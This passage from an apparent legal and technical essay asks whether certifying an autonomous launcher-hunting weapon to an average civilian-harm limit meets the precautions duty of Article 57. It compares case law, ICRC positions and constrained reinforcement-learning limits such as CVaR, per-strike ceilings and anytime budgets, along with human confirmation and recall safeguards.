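In the HalfCheetah task, the adjusted penalty had the lower average cost but exceeded the limit more often. A certifier who compared two weapons by average deaths could likewise choose the one that exceeds the limit more often. In the Ant task, the adjusted penalty halved the number of violations, but each was about twice as large. Because the cost limit varied between deployments, these results don't show how often episodes exceed a fixed limit that the average meets.

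### Article 36 review and Directive 3000.09

Besides certifying an average, governments test weapons for the Article 36 review, in which a State determines whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all of its normal or expected uses. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must understand the weapon well enough to anticipate how it will operate. If a software update changes how the launcher weapon selects targets, the State must review it again.

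A weapon that regularly struck lorries in realistic trials should not pass such a review, and one that did well only in open country could pass on condition that the army keep it away from towns. The ICRC expects rigorous reviews to produce many restrictions of this kind. But "normal or expected" use is a forecast about a whole class of missions before anyone has planned them. A reviewer who approves the launcher weapon for rural roads has not checked who will be on a particular road at the time of an attack.

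The United States is not a party to the Protocol and has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as intended, including against adaptive enemies who use practicable countermeasures, and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. These requirements address several weaknesses of a simple average, especially that it doesn't account for enemies who adapt, but the directive sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths.

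Approval under the directive covers the weapon system, not a particular mission. The directive separately requires anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the system's use to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

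## Whether relying on the certificate is a sufficient precaution

Directive 3000.09 treats approving a weapon and using it with care as separate matters. The commander in the launcher case could answer that choosing an approved, well-tested weapon is the care that the law demands. At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. The duty of precautions is a duty to do what is feasible, not to achieve a result.
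2. Choosing the available weapon with the lowest tested civilian harm is a feasible precaution.
3. People may make the required legal assessments in advance and leave a machine to carry them out during the mission.
4. After activation, nothing more is feasible.

If these premises are all correct, the commander who activated the certified weapon complied with Article 57, even though the weapon later killed the family in the lorry. The first premise is correct, and the others have serious defenders.

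### One feasible step or all of them

Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify the target and to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and methods. Choosing a good weapon is one feasible step, but a commander who had a usable reconnaissance drone and didn't use it failed to take another. The fourth premise doesn't justify that omission, because it covers only the time after activation.

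A defender could reply that no commander can make every conceivable check, so the law has to ask whether the precautions were adequate overall, and that a long record of low harm is good evidence that they were. Paragraph 29 of the *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) gives this view some support. The report came from a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to open a criminal investigation into NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. It describes the duty to verify targets as high but not absolute. Commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means of identifying targets, but they and their aircrews need some discretion over which resources to use. The report adds that a finding of inadequate efforts should not necessarily rest on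 one incident alone. If precautions have worked in "a very high percentage of cases", a few failures do not necessarily make them generally inadequate.

NATO's record was good by the certificate's measure. The committee's figures were 10,484 strike sorties and about 500 civilian deaths, or roughly 0.05 deaths per sortie, half the limit of 0.1 in the launcher case. But the committee also examined individual incidents, including the bombing of a convoy that NATO planners belatedly recognised as partly civilian. It thought the aircrews could have benefited from viewing the convoy from a lower altitude early on, although it did not find the degree of recklessness needed for criminal charges.

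The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade helps the defender more. Planners meant to hit a Yugoslav procurement agency but located the wrong building, and the databases they checked did not show the embassy's correct position. The committee recommended no charges against the aircrew, who had attacked the target they were given, or against senior leaders, who had relied on wrong information from another agency. A generally sound process can therefore fail badly without anyone committing a crime. But in this case people had chosen a particular building and run checks on it.

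In paragraph 29, the committee treats the success rate of precautions that people took in real attacks as evidence of how well those precautions worked. The certificate gives a weapon's success rate in trials. A commander who relies on it alone has taken no precautions for the attack beyond choosing the weapon, so the high percentage is not evidence that the commander's own checks were adequate. The committee's advice also has limited legal weight, because the committee was not a court and was considering criminal liability, which requires more than a breach of Article 57.

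### Choosing the less harmful weapon

The second premise has a firm basis in the duty to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that this duty can oblige a commander to use an autonomous weapon. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians usually inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes that the centre's military value would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone armed with a gun would kill the soldiers and between three and five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that choosing the bomb would be illegal, unless the army had an overriding need to keep the drone for another mission.

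One objection is that the drone aims at civilians by mistake, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood answers that the rule of distinction governs attacks, and only people can attack. The commander directs both weapons at the command centre. Once deployed, the drone carries out a process, much as a shell follows the trajectory set by the gun. If a weapon's inability to tell civilians from soldiers made its use unlawful, the bomb would be worse, since it cannot distinguish them at all.

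Wood is persuasive about that building, but his figures are the expected deaths from each weapon there. His commander knows who works in the building and which objects the drone is likely to misread. Wood also insists that a system must be predictable enough for the particular mission. His argument therefore supports choosing the weapon with the lowest expected harm in this attack, which may not be the one with the lowest certified average.

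Suppose the army in the launcher case also has a drone with a human crew, and testers have measured both weapons on the same mix of missions.

| Scene | Share of missions | Expected deaths, autonomous weapon | Expected deaths, crewed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 90% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Village edge | 9% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Market | 1% | 5 | 1 |
| All missions | 100% | 0.095 | 0.136 |

The autonomous weapon has the lower average because the crew makes more mistakes in open country, where most missions are. In a market, the autonomous weapon's expected toll is five times the crewed drone's. A commander who had reports of launchers beside a market and chose by the average would send the more dangerous weapon. If the crewed drone was available and could do the job, that choice would breach the duty that the second premise relies on.

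Wood's command centre also differs from the launcher case because a person has already chosen the target, while the launcher commander specifies only an area and a type of object. A closer example from Wood is anti-tank weapons that recognise vehicles by sound or ground vibrations and may strike heavy construction vehicles by mistake. Wood thinks using them near such vehicles could still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no available weapon discriminates better and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. The ICRC is stricter. It would regard activating the weapon as an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids whatever the military advantage, if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. On either view, the commander has to find out what vehicles are in the area.

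### Artillery and cluster munitions

A defender of the certificate can point out that armies have always relied on averages from tests. Artillery officers know from test firing how widely shells scatter, but not where a particular shell will land, and nobody regards artillery as unlawful for that reason. It might seem unfair to demand more of a weapon that kills fewer people.

A common measure of scatter is the circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. Call it c. If shots scatter equally in all directions in a bell-shaped pattern, then

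chance of landing more than r metres from the aim point = (1/2)^((r/c)²)

If c is 100 metres, about 6 per cent of shells land more than 200 metres away and about 0.2 per cent more than 300 metres away. Real shells scatter more along the line of fire than across it, so gunners use separate figures for the two directions, but the same method applies. An officer who knows that a school stands 200 metres from the launcher can work out that about three of 50 shells will land at least that far from the aim point, though not necessarily toward the school. Moving the gun, changing the ammunition or firing fewer shells would change the forecast.

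An officer who chooses the aim point and knows what is around it can use a general test result to make a forecast for one attack. The officer cannot use the certificate's average this way, because the weapon has not yet chosen its aim points and the average combines all the places where it might choose them.

The *Gotovina* case shows the danger of applying a general figure without adjusting it to the circumstances. In August 1995 Croatian forces shelled Knin and other towns while retaking territory from Croatian Serb forces. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial chamber accepted that shells landing within 200 metres of a military target could have been aimed at it, and treated more distant impacts as evidence of unlawful shelling. It convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

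The appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2012 by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that the trial chamber had erred in deriving the 200-metre margin. No evidence supported that figure, and the trial chamber had applied it uniformly despite hearing that accuracy depended on factors such as wind and air temperature. The trial chamber had used the margin to infer what the gunners were aiming at, so the case does not decide how much testing satisfies Article 57. But it suggests that a weapon's general accuracy helps in judging a particular attack only if someone has related it to the conditions of that attack.

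Cluster munitions offer a closer precedent for an official limit on average performance. They scatter many bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians long afterwards. In 2008 the US Department of Defense decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, though it abandoned the deadline in 2017. One M26 rocket carries 644 bomblets, so even at that rate it would leave about six unexploded. A commander would still need to know whether those six were likely to land in an abandoned trench or in a field that farmers were about to plough.

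The ICRC explains that the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain munitions from its ban based on their design, not a permitted failure rate. An exempt munition must have fewer than ten bomblets, and each bomblet must detect and engage a single target object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. These requirements apply to every munition, so a good result in one place cannot compensate for a bad one elsewhere. They do not replace precautions, since a munition that meets them can still hit the wrong vehicle.

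A learned policy's mistakes also differ from random scatter. Wind is as likely to carry a shell away from a house as towards it. The launcher weapon errs when something resembles a launcher, so its mistakes will cluster where there are similar vehicles, such as on a road full of loaded lorries. Ten shells aimed at the same launcher will land in ten places around it, whereas ten weapons with the same policy, viewing the same lorry from the same angle, would probably all mistake it for a launcher.

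If testers have measured how often the weapon strikes the wrong vehicle on roads like this one, a commander can use that rate to forecast incidental harm, much as a gunner uses a shell's scatter. The comparison fails for verification. Before a gunner fires at a launcher, somebody has to check that it is a launcher, and scatter affects only where the shell lands. The autonomous weapon's errors occur in the check itself. A low error rate is a reason to trust that check, but only if the law allows a weapon to make it.

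### Whether a machine may make the legal assessments

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires a certain analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He says the standard should be the best possible application of the law, even if a machine achieves it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually.

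Jensen supports this with an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to bomb an enemy position, but bad weather hides it. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis, and has to trust the aircraft's computer, the weapon's guidance system and the staff who approved the target. A targeting team that included a lawyer had reviewed the target before the flight, so the example shows that the person who releases the weapon need not do the analysis personally, but not that nobody has to examine the particular target.

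William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, reads the treaty similarly. According to Sari, Boothby (2025), in *AI Warfare and the Law*, calls Article 57(2) "agnostic" about whether a human or a machine takes the precautions. Boothby reasons that if an autonomous weapon decides what to attack and nobody could ensure compliance beforehand, the system itself must make the legal determinations. He is much more cautious about whether it can. In earlier work, he thought such weapons were unlikely to comply in the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians. He also wrote that if only a crewed mission could verify the target, an army should send one instead of an autonomous mission.

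Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti take the opposite view in a 2016 chapter on the obligation to exercise discretion in warfare. They borrow the administrative law principle that officials with power over people must use their judgement and may not bind themselves in advance to a rigid rule. An army has that kind of power over civilians in its path. A weapon policy fixes the response before anyone knows the circumstances, so in their view even a good record would not make up for the lack of discretion. Without exceptions, their argument would also condemn the automatic guns that have defended warships against missiles since the 1980s, which few States consider unlawful. The argument is more convincing for a road with families on it, where a person might notice a reason to hold fire that the designers never considered.

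The ICRC allows machines to perform technical tasks but holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. It does not think that instructions given in advance, or technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse, fulfil the duty of precautions on their own. If that is right, evidence that such a feature works well cannot fulfil the duty on its own either.

Sari objects that these premises would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most States believe. If only people may make the legal determinations, and must make them before activation, nobody can verify the particular object that the weapon will strike, because nobody yet knows what it is. Sari therefore rejects the premise that only people may make the determinations. He adds that the French text of Article 57 uses "ceux qui", a phrase not confined to natural persons.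 He also argues that a machine can apply the treaty's presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable level.

The ICRC could reply with the example of a ship alone on the open sea whose guns fire only at objects approaching at the speed of a missile. The captain can judge in advance that anything that triggers the guns will be a lawful target, without knowing which missile will come. Sari could answer that this verifies a class of objects rather than a particular one, but civilians are equally safe either way. The reply depends on keeping civilian objects that resemble targets out of the weapon's reach, so it does not help a commander who sends the launcher weapon over a road used by lorries.

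Sari argues that if people can feasibly verify the target themselves, and with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires their involvement, other things being equal. He would leave the whole task to a machine only if it can reach the required level of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs any likely humanitarian harm. Whether these two conditions are met depends on the particular attack.

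Governments have not settled the dispute. The UN expert group's draft text of June 2026, which Sari describes, provides that autonomous weapons "must only be used" in accordance with IHL. An earlier version had "may" instead of "must", and all delegations supported the change. The draft calls for human judgement and control, but not for constant direct control. The appropriate level depends on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Several delegations objected that this standard was too vague and did not clearly reflect existing law.

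One paragraph of the June draft requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. Sari thinks this could mean either that people must make every legal assessment themselves or only that a person must answer for assessments that a machine helps to make. The chair's commentary does not resolve the ambiguity. Reading the certified average would not be enough on either interpretation, because even a person who only answers for the machine's assessments needs to know how it makes them. The draft was a negotiating text for a group that works by consensus and was due to report to the Review Conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons in November 2026. It is evidence of what governments were prepared to discuss, but it does not create new obligations.

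Even if Jensen and Boothby are right about the law, the third premise would not make the argument succeed. Jensen requires the weapon to be able to distinguish lawful targets, apply proportionality, choose the least dangerous of several similar targets and cancel an attack, and he expects a rigorous legal review to confirm these abilities. Measuring the average number of deaths does not test these abilities. For example, the policy that always strikes meets a limit of 0.1 without assessing proportionality.

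Testing the abilities directly would be difficult. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a system learns from precisely labelled examples, while terms such as proportionality may be deliberately vague to allow for context. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* also describes this tension between fairly indeterminate law and AI's need for clear parameters. Testers could ask experienced commanders to label a thousand scenes, but the commanders would disagree on some. The results would still be more relevant to Article 57 than a count of deaths.

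### After activation

The fourth premise is true of some weapons. Jensen accepts that attackers cannot cancel certain attacks, such as a shot from a field gun, after launch. Wood likewise treats everything that happens after deployment as the execution of a process. The defender asks why the law should require a way to call back the launcher weapon if it permits a shell that nobody can call back.

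One reason is the time between launch and impact. A shell usually lands within a minute or two of firing, so what the gunner knew at launch is still mostly true on impact. The launcher weapon may search for three hours, and a column of refugees could come onto the road in that time. Jensen, one of the most permissive lawyers in the debate, also does not give autonomous weapons the same latitude as shells. He says they must all be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence from outside or from their own sensors. A certified weapon without that ability would fail his test.

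The ICRC argues more generally that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify omitting a precaution that is feasible in the circumstances of the attack, including one that would have been feasible with a different weapon. Its examples are a weapon that selects and strikes targets too fast for anyone to intervene, and a weapon whose use makes an effective warning to civilians impossible. If a different weapon would allow the intervention or the warning and reduce the harm, the commander may have to use it.

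The ICRC's position requires the commander to compare the feasible options, and military considerations count in deciding what is feasible. Artillery may therefore still be the right choice for an army that has guided missiles an operator can steer away from a target at the last moment. For example, the army may have only four of the missiles left and need them for targets in a city, or the launchers may be about to fire with only the artillery in range.

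The same comparison applies to having an operator confirm the launcher weapon's targets. Suppose launchers in this region usually stay in one place for 20 minutes, and an operator with a video link needs one minute to check an image. Confirming each target would sacrifice little military advantage and might have saved the family in the lorry. If the launchers leave after two minutes and the link takes five, they would be gone before the operator could confirm them. Sari accepts that human involvement is not feasible when the delay would make the military advantage "essentially evaporate". The certificate doesn't state how long launchers stay in place or how long confirmation takes.

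Enemy jamming can make the fourth premise true of a particular flight, but a commander who expects to lose contact has reason to take more care before launch.

### The certificate's contribution to each duty

The certificate can still help a commander comply with several parts of Article 57, especially if the testers published their detailed results along with the average.

| Duty | What the certificate or its test results can contribute | What the commander still needs |
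|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Evidence of which conditions make the weapon more dangerous | Attention to those conditions throughout the operation |
| Verify the target | The rate at which the weapon mistakes other vehicles for launchers, which bears on the reliability of its information | Confirmation that this object is a launcher, by a person or by a machine that can lawfully and reliably provide it |
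| Choose weapons and methods | A comparison with other weapons in similar scenes | Knowledge of today's alternatives, and a choice of area, hour and warhead |
| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | A first estimate of civilian harm | Information about who is there and what destroying the launcher would achieve |
| Cancel or suspend | Nothing from the average, though separate trials could show how reliably the weapon breaks off an attack | A person or system able to notice the problem and stop the weapon in time |
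| Warn civilians | Almost nothing | A decision about whether a warning is possible and how to give it |
| Choose the least dangerous target | Nothing from the average, though separate trials could show how the policy chooses between launchers | A way to make that choice once the weapon has found them |
| Take reasonable precautions in the air | Evidence that the army tested the weapon before flying it | The precautions that this flight requires |

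Relying on the certificate comes closest to being a sufficient precaution when the commander has almost no other information. Suppose launchers are about to fire on a town from an area the army cannot observe. Jamming has cut every link, no other weapon can reach the area in time, and nothing the commander knows distinguishes the area from the scenes in the trials. The certified average may then be the best available forecast of civilian harm, and choosing the certified weapon and setting tight limits on its search may be all that anyone can do. Activating the weapon could well satisfy the duty in those circumstances, provided that the advantage of stopping the launchers justifies the expected harm and the weapon itself can verify what it strikes. The commander would have learned all this by asking about drones, links, other weapons and the people in the area, and an investigator would need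 a record of those inquiries as well as the certificate.

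## Limits and safeguards closer to the per-attack duty

Most commanders will know more about an area than the one facing those launchers, so they will need a certificate that does more than limit average harm. A ministry could certify the weapon to a stricter kind of limit, and the army could restrict where, when and how it operates. Both measures would bring the certificate closer to the particular attack, but the weapon would destroy fewer launchers.

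### Limits on rare and severe harm

We can compare limits using the three scenes from the earlier calculation. We treat each scene's figure as the exact harm from a strike, which is 0 deaths in open country, 0.5 at a village edge and 5 in a market. Half a death is artificial, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. X is the harm from one mission.

A ministry worried about massacres might limit the probability of serious harm:

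P(X > 1) ≤ 0.05

At most 5 per cent of missions may then cause more than one death. Only market strikes do so, and markets make up 1 per cent of missions, so the policy that always strikes passes. It would still pass if every market strike killed 500 people, because the limit restricts only the share of missions that cause more than one death.

Probability limits are also hard to train for. According to Wachi and colleagues, most researchers replace them with an easier limit, such as one on the expected number of dangerous events. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one such event, so keeping it under a limit keeps the probability under that limit too. But the expected number is still an average, and in the launcher case, with one strike per mission, limiting it would allow the same market strikes.

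A limit on the worst cases does measure their severity. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, use the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average harm in a chosen share of the worst episodes. For the worst 1 per cent of missions and a limit of one death, it is

CVaR(X) = min over u of { u + E[max(X − u, 0)] / 0.01 } ≤ 1

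For the policy that always strikes, the minimum occurs at u = 0.5 and equals 0.5 + (0.01 × 4.5)/0.01 = 5. The worst 1 per cent of missions are the market missions, which kill five people each, so the policy fails. For a policy that spares every market, the worst missions are at village edges and the figure falls to 0.5.

The result depends on the exact formula. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a shorter formula, the average of all outcomes at or above the cut-off for the worst share. The two formulas give the same result when harm varies continuously. But here the cut-off for the worst 1 per cent falls at 0.5 deaths, so the shorter formula averages the market strikes with all the village strikes. That average is 0.95 deaths, so the policy that always strikes passes.

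Even the right formula can permit rare disasters. If markets made up only 0.1 per cent of missions, the worst 1 per cent would be one-tenth markets and nine-tenths village edges. The average would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is within the limit, so the weapon could strike in every market. With the original mix, a policy that chose at random could strike in one market out of nine and meet the limit exactly.

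### A ceiling on each strike

The ministry could stop averaging across scenes and allow a strike only if

E[harm from this strike, given the scene] ≤ 0.5

This ceiling rules out every market strike, however rare markets are. The average falls from 0.095 to 0.045 deaths per mission, and the army leaves 1 per cent of the launchers unstruck. In the town where half the launchers are at village edges and a fifth are in markets, the average would be 0.25 deaths per mission, instead of the 1.25 from always striking. An average of 0.25 is above the old limit, but no single strike exceeds the ceiling. Engineers could enforce the ceiling with the kind of separate filter that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, and testers could check that filter on its own.

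If the weapon carries several missiles, harm can add up over strikes that each pass. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a limit on all the harm still to come:

E[harm from now on, given everything so far] ≤ θ(s)

The condition must hold at every point the policy could reach, and the threshold θ can vary with the current state s. With a threshold of 0.5 everywhere, a weapon that finds four launchers at a village edge is allowed to plan a strike on only one of them. Gan and Mandal have in mind cases like a robot entering a crowded area, where a low average risk at the start of its journey gives the people there little assurance of safety.

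In one of their examples, two routes lead to the same place, and the threshold is stricter on one route than on the other. Their limit then has the odd effect that the best policy acts or holds back depending on which route was taken. A launcher weapon could likewise strike at one village edge and hold fire at an identical one because it had flown in from a different district.

### Limits that hold in every run

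McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, go further and require the accumulated cost to stay within a budget B at every moment of every run:

P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every step k) = 1

They prove that policies designed for limits on averages or probabilities can exceed this limit by any amount. With a budget of one death, the launcher weapon could never strike in a market. If it carried several missiles, it could strike twice at village edges but not a third time, so it would have to keep a running total to avoid stopping too early or risking going over.

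Finding the best policy under such a limit is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem contains the classic knapsack problem, with each possible strike as an item that has a value and a weight, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as strikes are added. McMahan and Zhu make many cases manageable by treating the running total of harm as part of the state, which works well if harm takes few distinct values. Otherwise engineers can round the totals and accept a small overshoot of the limit. In tests on toy problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded one, with a tolerance of 10 per cent, handled 100 steps in about two seconds.

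*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends this kind of result to probability limits and to mixtures of different limits, again if small violations are acceptable. Computing time is therefore a weaker objection than it was, although a weapon with a camera faces far more situations than these models contain.

Requiring the limit to hold in every run is a bigger problem because real harm is uncertain. If a strike in open country has a one-in-a-million chance of killing two people hidden in the grass, it could break a budget of one death, so the weapon may never fire. To make the weapon usable, engineers would have to leave such chances out of the model or apply the budget to estimated harm, and the guarantee would then cover estimated rather than actual deaths.

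The table compares the best policies under each limit, for missions with one strike and without random choices.

| Limit | Market launchers | Average deaths | Launchers destroyed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 0.1 deaths | Strikes | 0.095 | 100% | Harmless missions offset deadly ones |
| More than one death in at most 5% of missions | Strikes | 0.095 | 100% | Ignores how many people die |
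| Average of at most one death in the worst 1% | Spares | 0.045 | 99% | Rarer disasters can still pass |
| At most 0.5 expected deaths per strike | Spares | 0.045 | 99% | Harm adds up over several strikes |
| At most one death in every run | Spares | 0.045 | 99% | Uncertain harm can rule out every strike |

### Errors in the estimate and the value of the target

During a flight, the weapon estimates harm using its own sensors and software. If awnings hide nine out of ten people in the market from the camera, the software puts the toll of a strike at 0.5 instead of 5, and the ceiling permits the strike. Even a much lower ceiling would not save the family in the lorry if the software classified the lorry as a launcher, counted the people inside as its crew and estimated civilian harm at zero.

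He and colleagues warn that a policy can do well on a worst-case average and still act unsafely when its observations are slightly wrong. They calculated the range of actions that trained navigation policies might take under small sensor errors, and checked whether the whole range stayed within safety margins. The method with the lowest average cost did worse on this check than their own method, and collided in 4 per cent of runs, compared with 1.7 per cent for theirs. Another method, which also limited the worst cases, collided in 24 per cent. Results varied between runs, but the choice of limit clearly did not determine how safe a policy was. A ministry could require a similar check for the launcher weapon, though it would cover only small errors in sensor measurements, not people the sensors cannot detect.

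People make the same kind of error. Defense Daily, a trade publication, describes an American strike on two snipers in a building in west Mosul in March 2017. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know that more than 100 civilians were inside. They died when the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted. The investigating officer concluded that the approving officer would have refused the strike had he known about them. A ceiling on expected deaths would have made no difference unless someone had discovered the civilians.

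Like the average, a fixed ceiling ignores military advantage. It would permit an attack expected to kill 0.4 civilians when the target is an almost worthless launcher, but forbid one expected to kill five civilians in a market, even if the launcher there was about to kill 50 people in a town. Sparing that launcher would be lawful, but the people in the town would die.

American forces once set ceilings on expected civilian casualties that varied with the target. Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel, told Defense Daily that the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. If a strike was likely to exceed the value, the strike commander had to ask a higher authority. The Pentagon abandoned the system in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued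 that lower values had led to better outcomes for civilians. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, objected that the military did not compare predicted deaths with actual ones, so nobody knew whether the predictions were accurate.

Designers could build a similar scale into the weapon by making the threshold depend on the target, as Gan and Mandal's model allows. That would help if the sensors could distinguish a launcher preparing to fire from an empty one. But the sensors could not detect that the town in range had been empty for a week, which headquarters might know.

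A ceiling also does not require the weapon to minimise harm. Like a loose average limit, it lets the weapon strike immediately even if a short wait would spare every civilian.

### Decisions after the weapon finds a target

Sari's three options apply once the weapon has found a particular launcher: a person can assess the attack, the machine can assess it, or the weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

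Breaking off the attack when the weapon detects people is the simplest safeguard to test on the launcher case. If the weapon detects people perfectly and strikes only in open country, it kills no civilians and destroys 90 per cent of the launchers. In the town it would destroy only 30 per cent. If it misses the people in one populated scene out of five, it causes 0.019 deaths per mission in the original mix, more than half of them in markets. Sari adds that avoiding all damage to civilian objects is harder than avoiding harm to people. Even open country has barns and irrigation pumps, and a weapon that broke off for every one of them would destroy even fewer launchers.

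Human assessment saves some of those strikes. Suppose the weapon attacks launchers in open country on its own but refers every launcher near people to an operator. In 1,000 missions with the original mix, the operator would receive 100 requests. If a fifth of those launchers drove away before the operator answered, the army would lose 20 strikes to the delay, plus any the operator refused. If the weapon broke off every time instead, the army would lose all 100. In the town, seven missions in ten would need an operator, so the delay would matter much more.

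To judge proportionality, the operator needs not just a picture of the launcher but also information about what it is about to do and who is likely to be nearby, perhaps from reports the weapon has never received. The operator must also be willing to refuse. Gersten recalled that whenever he asked for a higher casualty value, the head of US Central Command told him to do what he thought best. That may have been justified trust in an experienced officer on the spot, but referring a machine's requests to an operator would be pointless if the operator approved them as readily.

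Machine assessment avoids the delay and works without a link, but Sari doubts that current systems can judge proportionality, and he says almost everyone shares that doubt. The ceiling on expected deaths is a crude form of machine assessment because it automates the estimate of harm but leaves out military advantage. To test a fuller version, a ministry would need scenes in which the crowd stays the same and the launcher's value changes.

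These options can also be combined. For example, the weapon could refer doubtful cases to a person while it has a link and break off the attack when it does not. None of the options helps if the weapon classifies a lorry in an empty field as a launcher with high confidence. It would neither refer the case nor break off, so the army would have to require confirmation of the target itself as well as the harm around it.

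### A working means to cancel

An attack can be cancelled only if somebody or something notices the problem and the order to stop takes effect before the strike. The ICRC wants designers to let the user monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Where this is not possible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched.

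A recall link may fail when the commander most needs it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that designers sometimes add autonomy for situations in which the operator loses contact with the weapon. The army therefore has to decide beforehand what the weapon will do without a link. If it keeps searching, nobody can call it off when families start using the road. Stopping is safer for civilians, but it lets the enemy defeat the weapon by jamming the link, so an army facing constant jamming would get little use from it.

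Testers can measure how reliably recall works. By the rule of three, 300 successful recalls without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, provided that the jamming and distances in the tests were like those in the war. Testers should also measure how late a recall still works. If the weapon cannot abort in the final five seconds and a picture takes ten seconds to reach the operator, the operator cannot react to anything that appears in the last 15 seconds. A timer that made the weapon self-destruct after four hours would have stopped it from roaming indefinitely, but would not have prevented its strike on the family in the fourth hour.

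### Narrower missions

The ICRC recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, limiting the area and duration of each operation and the number of strikes, and keeping the weapons away from civilians and civilian objects. These limits are proposals for a new treaty, so breaching one is not automatically unlawful today. But the ICRC bases them on existing law, because the advance assessment that law requires of the commander depends on them.

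The arithmetic of averages supports this. Suppose that every strike a mission could produce has an expected toll between a and b. Their average m lies between the same two figures, so

|expected toll of any possible strike − m| ≤ b − a

When the weapon can reach all three scenes, the gap b − a is 5 deaths, and we can infer little about any particular strike from the average. If the boundary keeps the weapon away from markets, the gap shrinks to 0.5. If it also excludes village edges, the gap is zero, and the average is correct for every strike that could occur. The boundary has to follow where people are today, which may differ from where an old map shows them.

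Time limits work in a similar way. Suppose groups of civilians enter the search area at random, once every six hours on average. The chance that at least one group arrives during a three-hour flight is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. During a ten-minute flight it is about 3 per cent. A check made just before launch will therefore usually still be accurate after ten minutes, but will often be out of date after three hours.

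Short flights also find fewer launchers. If one comes into view once an hour on average, a three-hour search has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a ten-minute search only 15 per cent. An army with a reliable link to the weapon could find more of them by letting it stay in the air for three hours while requiring a person to renew its permission to strike every ten minutes. Each renewal would have to follow a fresh look at the area, because otherwise it would add no safeguard to a three-hour flight.

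Limiting the number of strikes limits the harm from a repeated mistake. If the weapon misidentifies one lorry in a convoy, it will probably misidentify the next one too. Requiring someone to examine the result of the first strike before the weapon can strike again could prevent the second error, though not the first. Restricting the type of target makes the first error less likely. The ICRC notes that a weapon is less likely to confuse a merchant vessel with a type of warship or submarine than to confuse lorries full of fleeing civilians with similar requisitioned lorries. Launchers fall between the two, since they are military by nature but may resemble loaded lorries.

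The table matches these measures to the duties in Article 57.

| Measure | Duties it supports | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the worst 1% of missions | Estimating harm before launch | Finding out the likely harm in this area |
| Ceiling on expected deaths per strike | Refraining from disproportionate attacks | Weighing military advantage, minimising harm below the ceiling |
| Human assessment after a target is found | Verification, proportionality, choosing between targets | Getting good information and an answer in time |
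| Machine assessment | The same duties, if the machine can perform them | Showing that it can |
| Breaking off when civilians are detected | Minimising harm, refraining from disproportionate attacks | Finding people the sensors miss, confirming the target |
| Working recall | Cancelling or suspending an attack | Noticing the problem |
| Limit on target type | Verification | Confirming the particular object |
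| Limits on area, duration and number of strikes | Choosing methods, constant care | Checking that today's conditions fit the assumptions |
| No civilians or civilian objects in reach | Minimising harm | Making sure that the area is empty and stays so |

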